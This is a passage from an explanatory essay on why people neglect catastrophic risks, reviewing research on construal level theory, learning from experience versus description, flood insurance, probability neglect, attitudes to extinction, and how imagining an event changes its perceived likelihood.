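Unlike a statistical correction, new data don't depend on assumptions about which results went missing. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), presented at a conference in Budapest, repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies, each with 2.5 times as many participants as the original, for a total of 6,513. Nineteen of the 20 failed to replicate. The average effect was below a correlation of 0.10, which is equivalent to an effect size of about 0.2.

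### The 78-laboratory study

The largest test so far involved 11,775 people at 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions, and ran from July 2023 to October 2024. Calderon and colleagues, who published the results in 2026, registered their methods and the code for the main analysis before collecting data, so they could not choose an analysis to suit the results.

Each participant took part in one of four experiments, with nearly 3,000 people in each. All four used the Behavior Identification Form, the questionnaire about locking doors from the 1998 experiment, with the list of activities adjusted for each. In the experiment on time, participants again imagined doing the activities either tomorrow or next year. In the one on space, they imagined activities in a new flat either just outside their own city or near a distant one, as students in New York had done in a 2006 experiment by Kentaro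 Fujita and colleagues.

The researchers found no suitable original experiment for the other two kinds of distance, so they designed one for each. In one, participants pictured the activities of a person either much like themselves or very unlike them. The other was about helping a friend who had either a 95% or a 5% chance of needing to move house. For these two experiments, the table compares the results with averages from the 2015 meta-analysis.

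| Kind of distance | Earlier effect (d) | 78 laboratories (d) | Plausible range | After correcting for pleasantness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.003 to 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Space | 0.55 | 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Social relation | 0.32 to 0.49 | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.19 | 0.006 |
| Likelihood | 0.50 | 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.11 | 0.03 |

Only time had a detectable effect in the predicted direction, and that effect was about an eleventh the size of the original. Participants who imagined next year chose an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19, compared with 9.09 for those who imagined tomorrow. If we again picked one person at random from each group, the one who had imagined next year would have the more abstract score about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

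A flaw in the questionnaire made social distance appear to have the opposite of the predicted effect. Before data collection, a reviewer had noticed that the abstract descriptions sounded nicer. Securing the house, for instance, seems more admirable than putting a key in a lock. In a separate test, about 300 people compared the two descriptions of each activity and rated the abstract ones as considerably more positive, by 0.75 standard deviations. Participants in the main study chose the more flattering descriptions, which were the abstract ones, for people like themselves. When the researchers allowed for this, the reversed effect disappeared. The correction slightly increased the effect of time and barely changed the other two.

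### The case for the defence

*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* (2026), a commentary published in the same journal as the study, *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science*, defends the theory. It argues that many participants were not paying attention, some were not native speakers of the language they were reading, and some translations lost the meaning. It also argues that the distances were confusing or weak, and that the questions meant to check whether participants had felt the distance did not test the versions actually used. The commentary reports that time affected abstraction both in a reanalysis of some of the data and in a new experiment.

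The complaint about attention is partly right, but too few participants were inattentive to hide the original effect. About 17% could not correctly say what they had just imagined, and removing them left the effect of time at 0.08. If inattentive people show no effect at all, more than nine in ten participants would have to be inattentive to shrink an effect of 0.92 to 0.08.

Bad translations should have made the results differ from place to place, but the effects varied between laboratories no more than chance would explain, and Calderon and colleagues found no sign that country or language mattered. The complaint about weak distances is harder to settle. Participants did rate next year as much further off than tomorrow, but each person rated a distance from an experiment they had not taken part in, so the ratings are only indirect evidence of what people felt during the main task. Laboratories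 where people rated the two distances as further apart did not find larger effects.

The questionnaire itself may be a bigger weakness. It covers only whether people think about why they do something or how, while the theory includes several other senses of abstraction. Of the 19 activities in the time experiment, five showed the predicted effect and five showed a clear effect in the opposite direction, which is odd if the questionnaire measures one thing. Still, scores do change with how people think. They differed by 1.42 standard deviations when the lead researchers directly asked people to imagine events more abstractly or more concretely. The researchers tested four other measures in the same way, and none worked as intended on a computer.

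Other researchers focus on improving the methods rather than judging the theory. A second commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, raises further questions about design and measurement and recommends that psychologists keep revising theories as evidence builds up. *A case study for optimizing research paradigms* proposes refining the measure and having each person describe both near and distant events. The second change removes differences between people from the comparison, so a study can detect much smaller effects.

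A more sensitive design might well establish that distance affects abstraction. The 78 laboratories did find a small effect of time, so the two sides disagree mainly about its size. The effect would have to be large to explain why people who expect a catastrophe don't worry about it, and the best evidence so far suggests that it is not.

### Does thinking abstractly lower estimates?

The 78-laboratory study did not test the second claim, because it measured how abstractly people described activities and collected no probability estimates. The audit drew its 20 studies from research on the theory in general, so it provides little evidence about this claim in particular.

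The main evidence comes from Wakslak and Trope (2009), *The Effect of Construal Level on Subjective Probability Estimates*. They put people into an abstract or a concrete frame of mind in several ways, sometimes with a task unrelated to the later questions, and then asked how likely various events were. In one question, participants judged how likely a man called Jack was to find a credit-card offer in his post. People in an abstract frame of mind gave lower probabilities. Wakslak and Trope's explanation was that people normally think abstractly about unlikely events, so thinking abstractly makes whatever they are considering seem unlikely too. But nobody knows the true chance that Jack will get an offer, so an experiment like this can't show which group was more accurate.

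Lermer, Streicher and colleagues (2016), in *Thinking Concretely Increases the Perceived Likelihood of Risks*, asked people to estimate risks of death, which can be checked against official statistics. They recruited 93 students and alumni of a Bavarian university for an online survey. One group read 30 words and named a specific example of each, such as "rose" for "flower". Another group named a broader category for each word, such as "plant", and the remaining participants did no word task. Everyone then estimated the chance that a person in Germany would die within a year from each of eleven causes, and the chance of dying from any cause, on a scale from 1 in 1 to 1 in 100 million.

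The concrete group's estimates averaged about 1 in 3,500, compared with 1 in 17,000 for the abstract group and 1 in 15,500 for those who did no word task. (These are geometric averages, which limit the effect of a few very high answers.) Naming roses instead of plants raised estimates about fivefold. Compared with doing no word task, concrete thinking raised estimates in this experiment, but abstract thinking hardly lowered them.

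| Causes of death | Official rate | Abstract group | No word task | Concrete group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very rare: concussion, flu, pedestrian accidents, medical complications | 1 in 350,000 | 1 in 44,000 | 1 in 27,000 | 1 in 7,400 |
| Less rare: traffic, alcohol-related liver disease, falls, suicide | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 3,400 |
| Common: pneumonia, heart attack, cancer, dying at all | 1 in 680 | 1 in 7,200 | 1 in 8,300 | 1 in 1,700 |

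Lermer and colleagues rounded each official rate to a power of ten before scoring accuracy. The table instead averages the exact rates from the same statistics. This makes the errors on common causes look smaller but doesn't change which group came closest.

Both groups overestimated the very rare causes, and concrete thinking made this worse. The concrete group's estimates were nearly 50 times too high, compared with about 8 times for the abstract group. Both groups underestimated the common causes, but concrete thinking reduced the error. The concrete group's estimates were about 2.4 times too low, compared with about 11 times for the abstract group. For the causes in between, the abstract group's estimates were slightly too low on average, and the concrete group's were about three times too high.

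In every row, the concrete group's estimates were four to six times the abstract group's, so concrete thinking raised estimates by about the same factor whether they had been too low or too high. It did not make people much better at telling common causes from rare ones. By the official figures, the causes in the bottom row are on average about 500 times as deadly as those in the top row, but none of the three groups put the ratio above about six.

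A uniform increase like this improves accuracy only for people whose estimates were too low. Lermer and colleagues accept that people need a rough idea of how likely an event is before they can choose the right frame of mind. That information is easy to find for deaths from flu. But someone who already knew whether her estimate for a war between nuclear powers was too low would not need the word task to correct it.

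Each group had about 30 people, so these figures are uncertain, and the evidence that concrete thinking raised estimates of the very rare causes fell just short of statistical significance. Two further experiments gave less support. In the second, 115 students and alumni estimated their own chances of dying from eleven of the causes (the researchers left out suicide for ethical reasons). The averages followed the same pattern, but the overall differences among the three groups were no longer statistically significant. The researchers suggested that people's optimism about themselves may have partly cancelled the effect.

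The third experiment tested 85 risk managers at a reinsurance company. For the very rare causes, managers who did no word task gave almost exactly the right estimates, while those who named specific examples gave estimates nearly 10 times too high. For the common causes, naming examples helped again. Those estimates were about 3 times too low, compared with about 13 times too low without the task.

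But managers who named broader categories gave almost the same estimates as those who named specific examples. The researchers concluded that the abstract task had failed, perhaps because it puzzled the managers and made them think harder about details. They left that group out of the comparison with official statistics. Alternatively, any strange word task may have raised the managers' estimates, in which case their improvement on common causes was not due to concreteness.

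These tasks tested whether a general frame of mind affects estimates. None of them asked anyone to imagine dying of flu or to picture Jack opening his post, so they can't show what happens when people read or imagine a concrete account of the danger.

### How much could abstraction explain?

We can roughly calculate how much distance lowers people's estimates if we assume that both claims are true and that the effects are as large as these experiments suggest. In the questionnaire's pretest, asking people directly to think abstractly or concretely moved their scores by 1.42 standard deviations. Suppose the German word task, which went with a fivefold difference in people's estimates, changed their thinking by the same amount. Moving an event from tomorrow to next year moved scores by only 0.08 standard deviations, about an eighteenth as much. The eighteenth root of five is about 1.09, so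 this delay should lower an estimate of 10% to about 9%.

The true figure would be larger if the word task affected people's thinking less than a direct request does, or if people think much more abstractly about 2060 than about next year. But even an effect five times as large would only lower the 10% estimate to about 6%. Sensible people disagree by more than that about the chance of a great-power war this century. If people badly underestimate distant catastrophes, abstract thinking caused by distance is probably a small part of the reason.

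### Do people see climate change as distant?

The theory can only explain inaction on a danger if people see that danger as distant. For years, psychologists assumed that people saw climate change this way. Lermer and colleagues, for example, suggested that because climate change is psychologically distant for many people, thinking about it concretely might make them behave in more environmentally friendly ways. They cited a British survey by Alexa Spence, Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon (2012), but that survey had found that climate change seemed distant in some respects and close in others.

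In *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (2023), Anne van Valkengoed, Linda Steg and Goda Perlaviciute reviewed opinion polls and academic studies from around the world. They concluded that most people see climate change as already happening and affecting places near them. They also found no consistent evidence that people who see it as closer do more about it, or that making it seem closer leads people to act.

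These polls record where and when people say climate change is happening, but someone can say it is happening here and now and still feel very little about it. That would be the same gap between what people say and what they feel that Fiske found with nuclear war, but distance could not be the cause. Climate change may also be unusual because, unlike a war that has not started, it gives people nearby heatwaves and floods to point to.

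## How do inexperience and the scale of a disaster weaken the response to it?

If abstract thinking explains only a small part of why people neglect catastrophes they believe in, there must be other causes. Most people have never lived through a catastrophe, and people seem to respond differently to risks they have experienced than to risks they have only read about. Feelings also respond poorly to probabilities and death tolls. Some people may also have sensible reasons for doing nothing.

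### Reading the odds and living with them

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues offered 100 students in Haifa a series of choices between two options, such as losing 3 points for certain or taking a 10% chance of losing 32. Half the students read the odds. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, one for each option, and each click drew a random outcome from that option. These students could click as often as they liked before choosing which button to play for real money, at 2 cents a point. For each choice, the table compares 25 students who read the odds with 25 who sampled outcomes.

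| Riskier option | Alternative | Took the riskier option after reading | Took it after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Winning 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Winning 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Losing 3 for certain | 36% | 72% |
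| 80% chance of losing 4 | Losing 3 for certain | 72% | 44% |

Choosing between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32 is like deciding whether to buy insurance, with the certain loss as the premium. That loss is slightly smaller than the gamble's average loss of 3.2 points. Of the students who read the odds, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who sampled. In all six choices, students who sampled acted as if the rare outcome mattered less than it did to those who read about it, although the difference in the second row could easily have been chance.

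The students who sampled typically clicked only about seven times on each button, and seven draws miss a 10% event about 48% of the time. Twelve of them saw the 32-point loss less often than its true rate, and all twelve took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Recent draws also mattered more. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of the final choices, while the first half predicted 59%. A rare event is unlikely to be among the latest draws, so it has less influence even on someone who has seen it.

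Other researchers objected that the students might have interpreted their draws sensibly but happened to get unrepresentative ones, as Barron and Ursino explain in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (2013). Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig examined this in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018), using more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The gap between learning from description and learning from experience averaged 9.7 percentage points. It was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a certain outcome, and close to zero when both options were gambles.

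Unrepresentative samples were the largest cause of the gap. In 36% of cases, people who sampled missed at least one possible outcome. But the gap still averaged 14.8 points in experiments designed to reduce or remove this problem, so unrepresentative samples can't be the whole explanation.

People usually give a described rare event more weight than it deserves, and Americans in the 1980s knew about nuclear war only from descriptions. But they had also lived through decades without one, which may help explain why they neglected the danger. In some later experiments, participants read the odds and then saw the result of every choice they made. Offered a certain loss of 1 or a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, they tended at first to accept the certain loss, but they switched to the gamble in fewer than five rounds, even though they had known the odds all along.

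### Forty quiet years

Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, whatever happened in earlier years. The chance of going 40 years without one is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. About 27% of people would see exactly one in that time, and 6% would see two or more. If everyone judged the risk only by how often they had seen the disaster, two-thirds would put it at zero and the rest at 2.5% a year or higher. Every individual would be wrong, even though their estimates would average the correct 1%.

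Floods hit different towns in different years, so people who have been lucky can learn from people who haven't. But a world war affects nearly everyone at once. If its yearly chance were 1%, a whole generation would have about a two in three chance of going 40 years without seeing one, and then nobody in that generation could correct the others from experience. Experience can't help at all with human extinction, because nobody alive can have lived through it.

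Flood insurance shows how people respond when they have both a description of a risk and their own experience of it. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, studied 18 years of policies from the American government's insurance programme, covering 643 flood disasters. The government publishes detailed maps of flood risk, on which the highest-risk zones have at least a 1% chance of flooding each year. It also sets insurance prices, which do not rise after a flood. Since most towns have decades of flood records, homeowners should learn very little from one more flood.

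Yet after a flood, the number of policies per resident rose by as much as 9 per cent. It then fell steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer detect an effect. More recently, Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke (2023), in *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption among US Households*, estimated a rise of 7 per cent in the year after a flood disaster, which disappeared after five years. They also found a much larger response when there had been a flood the year before.

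Seeing floods on the news had some influence too. In towns that did not flood but received the same local television stations as a flooded town, insurance rose by about a third as much as it did in the flooded town. The increase was no larger where the two towns had similar flood histories, although a flood in one should then be better evidence of the risk in the other.

The later decline in insurance could mean that people forget the flood, but homeowners who remember it may also move away and be replaced by newcomers who never saw it. Gallagher (2014) had figures for towns, not individual households, so he could not separate these explanations, but insurance did fall back faster in towns with growing populations. He found the pattern easier to explain if people gave old floods too little weight. He contrasted floods with a cluster of cancer cases, where residents' reactions did fit a sensible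 use of all the evidence. The cancer cases had occurred within three years, while a town's floods are spread over decades.

But the effect of a warning doesn't always fade. The economist Natalie Rickard used Facebook data to identify households whose friends elsewhere had been flooded. These households bought more insurance, and some raised their homes above flood level. Their response was still strong four years later.

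All these studies measure what people bought, so we can only guess at what they believed. A homeowner might buy insurance after a flood because she has raised her estimate of the risk, because she is frightened, or because the flood reminded her to fill in the form. Going without insurance may also be reasonable for someone who could afford the repairs, since the government charges most households 30 to 40 per cent more than their expected damage.

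### Feelings that ignore the odds

In "Risk as Feelings" (2001), George Loewenstein, Elke Weber and colleagues argued that people assess a danger's probability and severity but also react to it emotionally, and that when the two conflict, they often act on the emotion. The emotional reaction depends heavily on how vividly they can imagine the outcome and whether they have been through anything similar, and much less on probability. Part of the evidence came from experiments in which people waited for an electric shock they might or might not receive. Their heart rates and sweating increased with the strength of the shock they expected, but hardly changed with its probability, unless that was zero.

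If this is right, someone who learns that the chance of nuclear war has doubled from 5% to 10% may feel no different, because she pictures the same thing as before. If she pictures nothing, she may feel very little at either probability.

Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001) asked students how much they would pay to avoid a possible loss of $20 or a possible painful but harmless electric shock. To avoid losing the money, the typical student offered $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. To avoid the shock, the typical student offered $7 and $10. Making the bad outcome 99 times as likely increased the offers 18-fold for money but only 1.4-fold for the shock. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein later called this kind of response "probability neglect".

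Another experiment in the same paper did not replicate. In the original, most students preferred $50 to a kiss from their favourite film star when either was certain, but most preferred the kiss when the chance of getting either was 1%. Researchers in the Many Labs 2 project (2018) repeated the experiment with more than 7,000 people and found no such reversal. Participants were slightly less likely to choose the kiss at 1% than when it was certain.

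They did not repeat the shock experiment, but its result has another explanation. Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov (2010) pointed out that a 1% chance of losing $20 is easy to price because anyone can multiply the two numbers. A shock has no obvious dollar value to multiply, so people may respond weakly to its probability even if they feel little about it. A catastrophe is both frightening and hard to price, so under either explanation people would probably be insensitive to its odds.

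Strong feelings can also make people overreact to a danger. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2004) suggested that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, frightened Americans drove instead of flying, and that many died as a result. He found about 350 more road deaths in the last three months of 2001 than the average for the same months in the previous five years, which was more than the number of passengers killed on the four hijacked planes. In a later paper he estimated about 1,500 extra road deaths over twelve months.

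People who switched from flying to driving after the September 11 attacks took on more risk. Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan calculated in 2003 that attacks on that scale would have had to occur about once a month to make flying as risky as driving.

Other researchers have questioned how many people died this way. About 42,000 people died on American roads in 2001, so an extra 350 in three months is only about 3 per cent above normal, and the result depends heavily on what counts as normal. Jenny Su and colleagues (2009) found no nationwide increase in driving or road deaths. But they found more deaths in the north-east, along with more drivers caught under the influence of alcohol or drugs, and suggested stress was the cause. Garrick Blalock and colleagues (2009) estimated about 330 extra deaths a month in late 2001, after allowing for the weather and the economy.

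Estimates for those three months therefore range from none to nearly 1,000. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, Alejandro López-Rousseau found that Spaniards took fewer trains but did not drive more, and that road deaths did not increase. Many people clearly avoided planes and trains after these attacks, but it is much less clear that avoiding them caused many deaths.

### Counting the victims

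As the number of victims in a disaster rises, people's concern may grow too slowly, so that, for example, 100 times as many victims cause only ten times as much concern, or it may shrink. The psychologist Paul Slovic has argued that both happen, and calls the result psychic numbing.

In the best-known example of offers growing slowly with the number of lives saved, a survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to stop migrating birds drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average offers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. But the survey also gave these numbers as percentages of the bird population, from "much less than 1%" to "about 2%", and someone who read only the percentages might reasonably see little difference. In many other surveys, people do offer more to save more, although seldom in proportion.

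The claim that concern shrinks as the number of victims grows is more surprising and has less support. In Slovic's model, as *The elusive power of the individual victim* summarises it, people can pay attention to a single victim and picture her, which produces the feeling that leads them to help. In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) reported that compassion may begin to decline with the second person in danger. Describing several victims as a single unit could reverse the decline, which suggests that people feel less because they have trouble picturing separate victims.

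But *The elusive power of the individual victim* did not find that appeals about one victim work better than appeals about many. In a related 2007 study, Deborah Small, Loewenstein and Slovic found that people gave an average of $2.38 after reading about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and $1.14 after reading statistics about hunger in Africa. When Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the study in 2023 with about 1,000 people, they found no difference. Even if the original result had held up, it would not show that the number of victims made the difference, because Rokia's story was also more concrete and vivid than the statistics.

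Evidence from outside the laboratory has a similar weakness. *Negative Perception of the COVID-19 Pandemic Is Dropping* cites an analysis of news articles and social media posts in which fear and anger were more common in texts that mentioned fewer deaths. But the number of deaths may not explain the difference, because a text about one death may describe the murder of the writer's neighbour, while a text about a million may summarise a famine from a history book.

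### Is extinction much worse than near-extinction?

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills nearly everyone, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between the first two. He thought the difference between the last two was much greater, because only extinction would prevent future generations from existing.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested his prediction on 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States. They asked participants to rank three outcomes, in which no one, 80% of people or everyone died. A large majority ranked them in the expected order, and these participants were then asked which step was worse, the one from no deaths to 80% or the one from 80% to 100%. Each participant read one of five versions of the question.

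| Version | Britain: second step worse | United States: second step worse |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but any survivors' descendants reach a utopia | 77% | 67% |

Parfit was right about most people. Oxford students gave much the same pattern, with 37% choosing the second step in the plain version and 77% in the utopian one. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people concentrate on the immediate deaths. When the victims were zebras, or when nobody died, more of the British participants thought about what would be lost for good. (In the American sample, the difference made by infertility was too small to rule out chance.)

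With about 8 billion people alive, the first step kills 6.4 billion and the second kills 1.6 billion, so anyone who counts only deaths will correctly say that the first is worse. These results therefore shouldn't be read as numbness to large numbers. Philosophers disagree about the moral question of whether people who never come to exist count as a loss. But the reminder only told participants that humanity could have a long future if it survived, and it doubled the share who chose the second step. Many people therefore seem to leave out the long-term future until someone mentions it, although a few may have taken the reminder as a hint about the desired answer.

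Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), who writes about the dangers of AI, thinks people reason differently when the subject is extinction. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, he observes that people who would be horrified by a plan to destroy Paris, or by their own child's cancer, discuss the end of humanity "with perfect calm", although it would kill everyone in Paris and their own children too. Some remark that the species may not deserve to survive. The end of the world is familiar from prophecy, novels and films, and he suggests that people therefore put it in a "separate magisterium", where they no longer treat deaths as bad or think predictions need expertise.

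Yudkowsky called this an anecdotal observation and noted that nobody had yet done experiments on the psychology of such risks. More recent surveys partly support his idea. In a separate American sample, Schubert and colleagues found that 78% of people called human extinction bad when they had to choose between "bad" and "not bad". In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked about extinction in the next 100 years and also allowed neutral and positive answers. About two-thirds of Americans called it bad, 7% good and about a quarter neither. Fewer would probably be neutral about the destruction of Paris. Still, most people do not treat extinction as a story, and some of those who didn't call it bad may have had considered reasons, such as the harm that humans do to animals.

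Coleman and colleagues also found a gap much like the one Fiske described in the 1980s. The median American put the chance of human extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant at 15%. But when Americans in another of the surveys ranked eight problems for society, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American thought the chance of extinction would have to reach 30% before preventing it should be society's top priority.

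These estimates may not be firm beliefs. In an earlier study that asked when humanity would die out, only about 3% of people named a time within the next 100 years. The rankings were hard to change. In an experiment with 1,000 people, Coleman and colleagues first asked half of them how likely the death of a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. Thinking about the city lowered the median probability they required for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but it did not significantly change how they ranked extinction against other problems. Teaching people to multiply a disaster's probability by its harm did not change their priorities either.

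### Reasons for doing nothing

People may avoid thinking about a danger because doing so is unpleasant. Emily Oster and colleagues (2013) studied people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder. A genetic test can show with certainty whether they will develop it, but few take the test. Those who had not taken it were too optimistic about their chances and made plans, such as when to retire, as if they were healthy. Avoidance may also explain some of people's apparent numbness to large numbers of victims. Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne (2011) found that people felt less compassion for eight victims than for one, but only when they expected to be asked for help. *Morality in the anthropocene*, a review, also reports that people are motivated to disengage when there are many victims. If so, people can feel compassion for many victims but suppress it.

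Avoidance is easier to understand when there is nothing useful to do. Huntington's disease has no cure, so learning a test result early brings distress and only limited benefits. By contrast, 92% of participants in one of the American surveys by Coleman and colleagues said that humanity could do something to reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly. But when another group rated how much different actors could achieve, on a scale from 1 to 7, governments scored 5.8 and ordinary citizens 3.0. Someone with these views could be very worried and still see no point in doing anything herself.

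People also look to one another to judge whether a situation is serious. Yudkowsky describes experiments from the 1960s in which smoke came under the door of a room where people were waiting. Of those waiting alone, 75% reported it. When participants sat with two people whom the researchers had told to ignore the smoke, only 10% reported it. Similarly, people who see others calmly ignoring a catastrophic risk may conclude that it isn't serious, and their own calm may reassure the others. But when Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) watched security camera footage of 219 public fights, they found that at least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten. A fight is easier to recognize as an emergency than smoke, which could be steam, and the evidence for most future catastrophes is similarly ambiguous.

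Finally, even people who are convinced of a danger may leave the cost of preventing it to others. Suppose a $10 billion programme would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone from 5% to 4%, and that 100 million households could fund it by paying $100 each. If they all pay, each person's risk of death falls by one percentage point. But if one household keeps its $100, the programme shrinks by one part in 100 million, and each person's risk rises by about one in ten billion. For someone who values her life at $10 million, avoiding that extra risk is worth a tenth of a cent, far less than the $100 she would pay. She might sensibly keep her money while supporting a tax that made everyone pay, including herself.

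Governments face the same temptation, because each country benefits from what the others spend. Some homeowners can also pass on part of their risk. *Understanding the Role of Home Equity in Flood Insurance Demand*, a working paper from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, finds that households buy less flood insurance when they have little equity in their homes. If a flood destroys the house, they can stop paying the mortgage and leave much of the loss to the lender.

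Leaving others to pay would explain why Americans in the 1980s favoured a nuclear freeze but gave no money to campaign for one. It does not explain why people ranked extinction sixth out of eight problems for society, because they could have ranked it higher without giving anything up.

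## Does imagining or reading about an event make it seem more likely?

If people neglect a catastrophe because they have never lived through one, imagining it or reading a story about it might supply some of the missing experience. Since the 1970s, psychologists have usually found that people who picture an event then judge it more likely, though they have mostly tested elections, illnesses and other fairly ordinary events. It is much less clear whether the new estimates are more accurate, because few researchers checked.

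### Imagining an outcome

Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning, and then to predict the real result. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) reported that students who had imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than did students who had imagined Ford winning. He then asked 93 students to imagine a good or a bad season for a college football team that had just won the championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups did not differ in the win-loss records they predicted.

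The experiments gave participants no new information about Carter, Ford or football, yet their forecasts differed depending on which outcome Carroll had asked them to imagine. At least one group must therefore have moved away from the best available estimate. Carter won, so the students who had imagined his victory made better forecasts, but only because Carroll happened to assign them the winner.

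In 1982 Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter found a similar effect for events in people's own lives. Participants who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to think the event more likely to happen to them. The researchers then went door to door in Arizona, where cable television was about to arrive. They described its advantages to some homeowners and asked others to imagine enjoying them. About 47 per cent of those who had imagined having cable later subscribed, compared with about 20 per cent of those who had only heard the description.

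That is a large effect on behaviour, but it may have little to do with how likely subscribing seemed. Homeowners decide whether to have cable, and picturing a comfortable evening at home may simply have made them want it.

Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, told 120 women at an American university about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some read about symptoms that most people have had, such as headaches, muscle aches and low energy, while others read about ones that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver and a malfunctioning nervous system. Imagining the common symptoms made the women think they were more likely to catch the disease. But women who tried to imagine the hard-to-picture symptoms thought they were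 less likely to catch it than women who had only read about them.

The same thing could happen with unfamiliar catastrophes. Someone who tries to picture an AI catastrophe and, like Carlsmith, comes up with little more than "nano-bots" may take this as a sign that it won't happen. A written scenario might avoid this problem by supplying the details.

None of these three experiments seems to have had a large, preregistered replication. Such replications undermined much of the research on construal level, so the true effects here may be smaller than the published ones.

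### Why imagining might raise estimates

The usual explanation is the availability heuristic. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one of their tests, which Kitzmann and Mistele describe in *The Availability Heuristic*, people estimated how many committees of two, or of eight, they could form from a group of ten. Both answers are 45, because every choice of two people leaves out the other eight. But small committees are easier to picture, and the typical estimates were 70 committees of two and 20 committees of eight.

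This shortcut often works. Tversky and Kahneman found that examples of common things were generally easier to think of. Someone who can easily recall three burglaries on her street probably lives in a riskier place than someone who can recall none. But after an exercise like Carroll's, a Carter victory comes easily to mind because the student has just pictured one, so the ease gives her no information about the voters.

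People also seem to treat the difficulty of recalling or imagining something as evidence against it. In 1991, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked participants to recall either 6 or 12 occasions when they had behaved assertively. Those who recalled 12 rated themselves as less assertive than those who recalled 6, apparently because the last few examples had been so hard to find. The women who struggled to imagine an inflamed liver may have reasoned in the same way.

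Wording alone can make examples easier to imagine. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* describes two experiments in which mock jurors read about a murder suspect whose DNA matched a sample from the crime. Jurors gave more weight to the suspect's claim that the match was a coincidence when the description made it easy to imagine other people who would also match. For example, if one person in 1,000 shares the DNA profile, about 1,000 residents of a city of a million would match. A juror who hears about those residents can picture some of them, but may not picture anyone after hearing only that there is "a 0.1% chance" of a coincidental match.

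Derek Koehler offered a different explanation of the imagination experiments in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). He argued that to imagine an outcome, people temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it would fit what they know. A student who imagines Carter winning starts noticing facts that would account for his victory, such as anger over Watergate, and pays less attention to facts that favour Ford. She therefore becomes more confident that Carter will win. On this view, any task that treats a possibility as true should have the same effect, whether or not it produces a clear mental picture. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) note that merely naming an outcome makes people think it more likely, and that the effect is especially strong when they also imagine or explain it.

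The experiments do not clearly favour either account. Carroll asked some of his students to explain the outcome as well as imagine it, and their predictions did not differ from those of students who only imagined it. He took this as support for availability, but Koehler could reply that both groups had assumed the outcome was true. The results for the invented disease fit availability more naturally, although Koehler could say that the strange symptoms did not match what the women knew about their own health.

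If imagining an event makes it seem more likely because people overlook the alternatives, asking them to think through an alternative should help. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman tested this in 1995 and found that explaining a second plausible outcome reduced the bias from explaining the first. By the same logic, people who read a detailed story of how a war begins might judge its likelihood better if they also pictured how the crisis could end peacefully.

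### Imagining it again and again

More recent experiments have examined what happens when people imagine the same event several times. Szpunar and Schacter (2013), in *Get Real*, had 30 students list people, places and objects they knew. The researchers combined these at random, and the students imagined an event in the next five years involving each combination, such as a certain friend, a baseball park and a mobile phone. Each student imagined 90 events, some positive, some negative and some neutral. The next day they imagined half of the events once and the other half four times, and rated how plausible each one was from 1 to 5. Afterwards, 15 of the students also estimated how many of their daily experiences over the next five years would be positive, negative or neutral.

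| Kind of event | Plausibility, imagined once that day | Plausibility, imagined four times | Expected share of future experiences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2.47 | 2.81 | 38% |
| Negative | 2.27 | 2.77 | 18% |
| Neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 | 44% |

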